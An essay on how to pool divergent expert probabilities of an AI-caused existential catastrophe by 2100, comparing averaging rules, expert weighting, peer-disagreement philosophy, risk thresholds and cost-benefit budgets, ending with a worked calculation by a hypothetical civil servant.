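A listener may be unable to tell whether the sceptic who puts the risk at 2% or the worried researcher who puts it at 33% reasons better, but she still has to decide how concerned to be. If she picks the estimate she likes, she ignores what she has learned about surveys, track records and motives. She needs a rule for combining several estimates into one figure or a range, and some idea of what a given figure would justify.

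### Put the estimates on one event and one date

An average is meaningful only if its estimates are about the same thing. The obvious target here is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Few published figures match it exactly, but some set limits. A forecaster's probability for the target can't be lower than her probability for a narrower event or an earlier date, or higher than her probability for a longer period.

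| Estimate | What it covers | Use for an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% (sceptics and concerned group, 2023) | Extinction or a lasting collapse by 2100 | Minimum, since it leaves out a takeover that billions survive |
| 3% and 0.38% (tournament, 2022) | Extinction by 2100 | Minimum |
| 5% (Carlsmith, 2021) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Minimum |
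| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | Maximum, since the period runs to 2123 |
| 2% to 10% (LEAP, 2026) | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | None |
| 21.5% (Delphi study, 2025) | Over a million deaths, or comparable harm, within five years | None |

The LEAP figure sets no limit in either direction, because it is for a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

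It is safer to treat Carlsmith's 5% as a minimum for the risk by 2100 than to convert it to that date. With a steady yearly chance, 5% over 49 years would become 1 − 0.95^(79/49), or about 8%, over the 79 years to 2100, but few people think the chance is steady. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration put most of the danger before 2100 and very little in the century after it.

The best pair to combine is 0.12% and 20%, because both groups answered the same question in the same weeks. The second figure is about 170 times the first, which makes the pair a hard test for any rule for combining estimates.

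### Rules for combining them

The median is the simplest way to combine the judgements. It works well for a large survey, where a few extreme answers barely affect it, but badly for the collaboration. With 11 people on each side and no overlap, the median lies halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group, so it depends on only two people's answers.

The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1 and reflect how far the listener trusts each source:

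p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The geometric mean of odds works with odds and multiplies them:

odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × …

A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. With equal weights, the combined odds are 1 to √(832 × 4), or about 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7%.

| | Equal weights | Double weight on the concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 13.4% |
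| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 4.0% |

So a listener can get anything from 1.7% to 13.4% out of the same two numbers without making a mistake.

#### The case for the arithmetic mean

Suppose one expert is right, the other has nothing to add, and you have no idea which is which. There is then a 50% chance that the true figure is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so your probability should be the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, makes this argument and adds that the geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric rule gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. You could rescale the results, but then your answer about one event would depend on whether you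 had also asked about the others.

A commenter replied with a lottery example in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a very good investment. The post's reply to this sort of worry is that no unreliable source can move an average of many probabilities very far. That is true, but when there are only two sources, one unreliable source can move the average a lot.

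#### The case for the geometric mean

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) interprets the geometric rule as averaging the experts' evidence. One advantage of the rule is that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose everyone agrees that the events of 2026 doubled the odds of catastrophe. Doubling each group's odds and then taking the geometric mean gives 3.4%, as does taking the mean first and then doubling. The arithmetic mean gives 16.8% if the doubling comes first and 18.3% if the averaging does.

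Neyman and Roughgarden also show that each rule corresponds to a way of scoring forecasts, the arithmetic mean to the Brier score and the geometric mean to a logarithmic score. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores can be very different, because a forecaster who gives a tiny probability to something that happens incurs a severe penalty. A listener choosing between the rules is therefore partly deciding how much the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters to her.

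The geometric rule has a weakness when applied to AI risk. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10%. Yet probably nobody, superforecasters included, can reliably tell 0.12% from 0.012% for an event like this. When researchers changed the format of the question, members of the public lowered their answers almost a millionfold.

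On 847 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric rule had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean (0.130 against 0.138, where lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference, lowering the scores to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively. But those questions settled within a few years, and few of them were similar to the question of human extinction.

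I think the case for the arithmetic mean is stronger here than that record suggests. The two groups spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about how the world works in general. It therefore seems more likely that one side is roughly right than that each holds half the evidence. For a listener who disagrees, the geometric mean is the better choice, and one who isn't sure can report both.

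#### Weights from past performance

Roger Cooke's "classical model" takes the choice of weights out of the listener's hands. Organisers ask each expert for ranges on a set of questions from the field whose answers the organisers already know. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the experts then get two scores. One is for calibration, meaning how well their ranges matched the true values, and the other is for information, meaning how narrow the ranges were. In the usual version the weight is the product:

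weight ∝ calibration × information (or zero, if calibration falls below a cut-off)

In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used this method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally overall, but much of that success was on the same questions used to set the weights, which makes any method look better than it is.

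Nobody has a good set of test questions for AI catastrophe. The closest are the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with how worried people were about the long run. Cooke's method would probably give the two sides similar weights, so anyone who wants to double the weight on one side will need another reason.

### Count independent voices, not people

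Neither mean can give an answer outside the range of the estimates, though the right answer sometimes lies there. If two experts both start at 10% and separately find evidence that takes them to 25%, each has found evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, and together the two findings justify 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that the arithmetic mean is, on average, not extreme enough. But two AI researchers have mostly read the same papers and seen the same incidents, so multiplying their Bayes factors would count most of the evidence twice.

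Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of overlapping opinions is worth. If n people have opinions with an average correlation of r, they count as roughly this many independent voices:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At r = 0 everyone counts in full, and at r = 1 the whole group counts as one person. The 59 people who gave estimates at the Summit on Existential Security work in a small field and read each other's work. If r is 0.3 for them, they count as 59 ÷ 18.4, or about 3 people. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the broadest question in the 2023 survey are scattered across the world. If r is 0.05 for them, they count as about 20 people.

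Adding people hardly helps after a certain point, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r. A million more summit attendees would bring the total to 3.3.

The correlations here are assumptions, since no one has measured them, and the counts depend heavily on them. If researchers learn their views from the same few teachers and headlines, so that r is 0.2, the 1,321 researchers count as only 5 independent voices. If the summit's attendees are more independent than they look, with r at 0.1, they count as nearly 9.

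The count of voices can be used to weight the two surveys when pooling their estimates. The summit's median was 25%, and the median among the 655 researchers asked about the next 100 years was 5%. Pooling them by the geometric mean of the odds gives 11.7% with equal weights and 6.4% with weights of about 3 for the summit and 19 for the researchers. This formula doesn't correct for who chose to attend the summit.

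In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who re-examined *When Prophecy Fails*) gives a good example of dependence among clever people. He quotes G. A. Cohen on the distinction between sentences that are true by definition and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford thought the distinction important, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly points out that a student who adopts her teacher's view may be *more* likely to be right, if the teacher is the better judge. But, as in Goldman's formula, her agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own view.

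### When equals disagree

The discussion so far assumes that the listener has no opinion of her own. If she has worked through Carlsmith's six steps and reached an estimate of 1%, she has to decide how far to move her estimate when someone equally well informed says 20%.

According to the equal weight view, she should give the other person's judgement the same weight as her own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for this with an example in which you and a friend, who are equally good at judging close finishes, disagree about whether Horse A or Horse B won a race. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga reasonably thinks this is absurd. David Christensen, who also defends the view, allows an exception. If you calculate that each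 person's share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you needn't give her answer equal weight, because an answer that strikes you as insane is usually wrong.

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions. Elga replies that we rarely regard our opponents on such questions as equals. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann already thinks Beth gets this sort of question wrong.

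The participants in the collaboration were in much the same position. A sceptic who thinks that long theoretical arguments usually fail, and that technology spreads slowly, will expect someone who disagrees on both points to be wrong about AI too. This may be why eight weeks of discussion changed their views so little. It doesn't show that they were right to keep those views, because the same reasoning lets two people ignore each other for ever. Elga thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

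Kelly once argued that if you have judged the evidence correctly, you may keep your opinion even when a peer disagrees. In the 2011 essay he takes a middle position, which he calls the total evidence view. Both the original evidence and the opinions of others count, and how much each counts depends on the case. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof, but whose colleagues, one after another, declare it unsound. She should become less confident, since she knows she makes mistakes. But a valid proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's doubts shouldn't lower her confidence to 50%. If thousands of people independently reject the proof, their opinions should outweigh it.

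Another problem with the equal weight view is that many good philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should, by its own standard, become less confident in it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*).

For most listeners the two positions lead to similar advice. Kelly lets you stand by your own assessment when the evidence behind it is very strong, and nobody has anything like a proof about AI catastrophe. A non-expert who reached an estimate of 1% in an evening should move a long way towards the people who have spent years on the question. But those people disagree with each other, so she will end up uncertain rather than in either camp.

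### The objection that the numbers are worthless

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no available method can justify one. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, because they know the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

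Their best argument is that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates every smaller risk. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a superforecaster's excellent record can't rule out that her 0.38% should be 0.0038%.

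They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers, and that a state owes people a better justification before it limits their freedom. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the exact figures mean little, but their argument doesn't favour one side as much as they think. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably *increase* the risk, as the essay maintains. A policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. They also make judgements about the size of the risk themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist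 with a probability of doom of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

Another reader pointed out that anyone's estimate of a risk may already assume that people will act to reduce it. A listener should ask whether it does. If someone puts the danger from asteroids near zero because people would deflect any that threatened us, it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme because of that estimate. Similarly, some sceptics give a low figure for AI because they expect smaller accidents to lead to protective rules, so their figure can't be used as an argument against making those rules.

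#### Ranges and thresholds

People often give a range when their numbers are unreliable, but Bates works out a whole distribution in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, but he warns that a mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

Someone who has to act still needs to average the estimates she finds plausible. If she thinks 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure for the chance of catastrophe, she should act as if the chance is about 10%, even if she would describe the danger as "quite possibly tiny".

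The better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts from the decision. A doctoral researcher whose comments appear on Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out which probabilities would change what anyone does. If a measure is worth taking at a 0.1% risk, people who estimate 1% and people who estimate 20% don't need to resolve their disagreement to decide on it. The estimates only have to be accurate enough to show whether the risk is above the threshold for acting.

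### Turn the range into a degree of concern

Regulators of dangerous machines already use risk thresholds. Aviation rules in the United States and Europe allow a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years.

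For comparison, here are the AI estimates as yearly chances, on the rough assumption that the risk is the same each year until 2100.

| Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 1 in 62,000 |
| 1.7% (geometric mean) | 1 in 4,300 |
| 10% (arithmetic mean) | 1 in 700 |

Even the sceptics' figure is above the benchmark for a large release of radiation, which is a far smaller disaster. A power company that gave the same figure for its reactor would have to explain why it was so high.

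The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because the nuclear benchmarks are for a single reactor and the world has more than 400. If each only just met the benchmark, a large release would happen somewhere about every 250 years. Nobody can check the 0.12% estimate, either, whereas regulators can check an engineer's figure by testing pumps and valves. But nuclear rules require the company to prove that a reactor is safe enough before switching it on, and a government could adopt that principle for AI without believing any particular estimate.

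#### What the risk is worth in money

Fixed limits don't account for a technology's benefits or the cost of safety. Economists weigh these by asking how much people would pay to reduce a risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. He notes that in the Covid-19 pandemic Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

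The same value gives a break-even probability for any single measure:

break-even probability = cost per person ÷ (share of the risk it removes × $10 million)

A measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs $30 a person is worth having at any probability above 0.003%, which is one-fortieth of the sceptics' figure. If it costs $85,000 a person, the break-even probability is 8.5%, which lies between the two estimates produced by different ways of combining the sceptics with the concerned group. The choice of pooling rule can therefore decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile, but it doesn't affect the case for a cheap one.

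Jones asks what the best total budget would be. In his model, people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing a single danger that arrives about ten years from now. At the best level of spending, s is the share of income spent, and it satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

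His main calculation uses a less cautious estimate of how effective spending would be. It starts from a 1% risk and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%.

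The right amount to spend is zero when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. On Jones's other main assumptions, spending is justified only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.25%, so a 0.1% risk justifies none. If the spending is five times less effective than Jones assumes, even a 1% risk justifies none. Nobody, including Jones, has data on effectiveness, so 15.8% is best read as a sign that small risks to everyone can justify large sums. It is also not obvious that safety research could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year without wasting most of it.

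In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) also asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which each doubling of income is worth the same, people should accept a 33% risk. If extra wealth loses value faster than that, the limit falls to 2% or below. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even people with this lower limit should accept about 25%, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. This reasoning applies only to someone who doesn't mind whether anyone is left afterwards.

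#### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some people care very much about the loss of future lives, and their reasoning can lead into the trap of Pascal's wager. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of ten million lives. By that standard, preventing a far-fetched extinction scenario could matter more than running every hospital in the country, and preventing an even more far-fetched one could matter more still. Narayanan and Kapoor think such reasoning drives much of the concern about AI.

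One way to fix this is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, say one in a million. But a thousand companies could each take a risk just below the cut-off and together create a risk of about one in a thousand. Another is to limit how bad any outcome can count, though people disagree about where to set the limit. A third is to recognise that when a chance is small enough, there is usually an equally plausible story in which the precaution causes the disaster, and the two possibilities roughly cancel out.

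The argument for acting on AI risk need not depend on enormous numbers of future people. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation, and a 1% risk still justifies heavy spending. A 1% chance of losing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. People buy fire insurance against chances smaller than 1%. A 0.1% risk justifies no spending in Jones's model, so tiny probabilities don't dominate the result. The accusation of Pascalian reasoning is fair against someone who puts the chance at one in a billion and still says we must stop everything, but not against someone who puts it at 5%.

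### One reader's calculation

Suppose a civil servant with no technical training has to advise on a budget for AI safety. She defines the event as an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and keeps three estimates: the sceptics' 0.12%, the concerned group's 20% and the AI researchers' 5%. The 5% covers slightly too long a period and the other two use too narrow a definition, but she has no good way to correct for either. She makes no separate adjustment for practitioners who feel calm about AI, because most of the surveyed researchers are practitioners and the 5% already includes their answers. She leaves out the summit's 25% because it would mostly repeat the concerned group's opinion.

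She gives the three estimates equal weight and takes the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to 2.4%. All three date from 2023, so she adjusts for what AI systems have done since. She accepts that this evidence doubles the odds, which raises the estimate to 4.8%. Before writing this down, she changes her choices one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Double weight on the sceptics | 2.3% |
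| Sceptics' estimate ten times lower | 2.3% |
| No allowance for evidence since 2023 | 2.4% |
| Survey of AI researchers left out | 3.4% |
| Double weight on the concerned group | 8.2% |
| Median instead of geometric mean | 9.5% |
| Arithmetic mean instead of geometric mean | 15.5% |

The choice of rule changes the answer more than anything else in the table. She decides to report a range of 2% to 15% and explain that the lower end comes from trusting the sceptics more and the upper end from thinking one side is simply right.

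Next she compares the range with Jones's break-even point, a quarter of 1% a decade. If the risk is the same in every decade, 2.3% by 2100 is about 0.3% a decade and 15.5% is about 2.3%. Both are above the break-even point, so on his main assumptions every estimate in the table justifies some spending. If the money is one-fifth as effective as he assumes, the break-even point rises to about 1.6% a decade, and only the arithmetic mean is still above it.

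She would get a different answer if she dismissed one side completely. With the sceptics alone, her estimate would be 0.24%, or about 0.03% a decade, which is too low for a large budget but high enough for the measure that costs $30 a person. With the concerned group alone, it would be 33%. To dismiss the concerned group, she would have to be almost certain that they are wrong, because under the arithmetic rule even a 10% chance that they are right adds 3.3 percentage points, more than ten times the sceptics' whole estimate.
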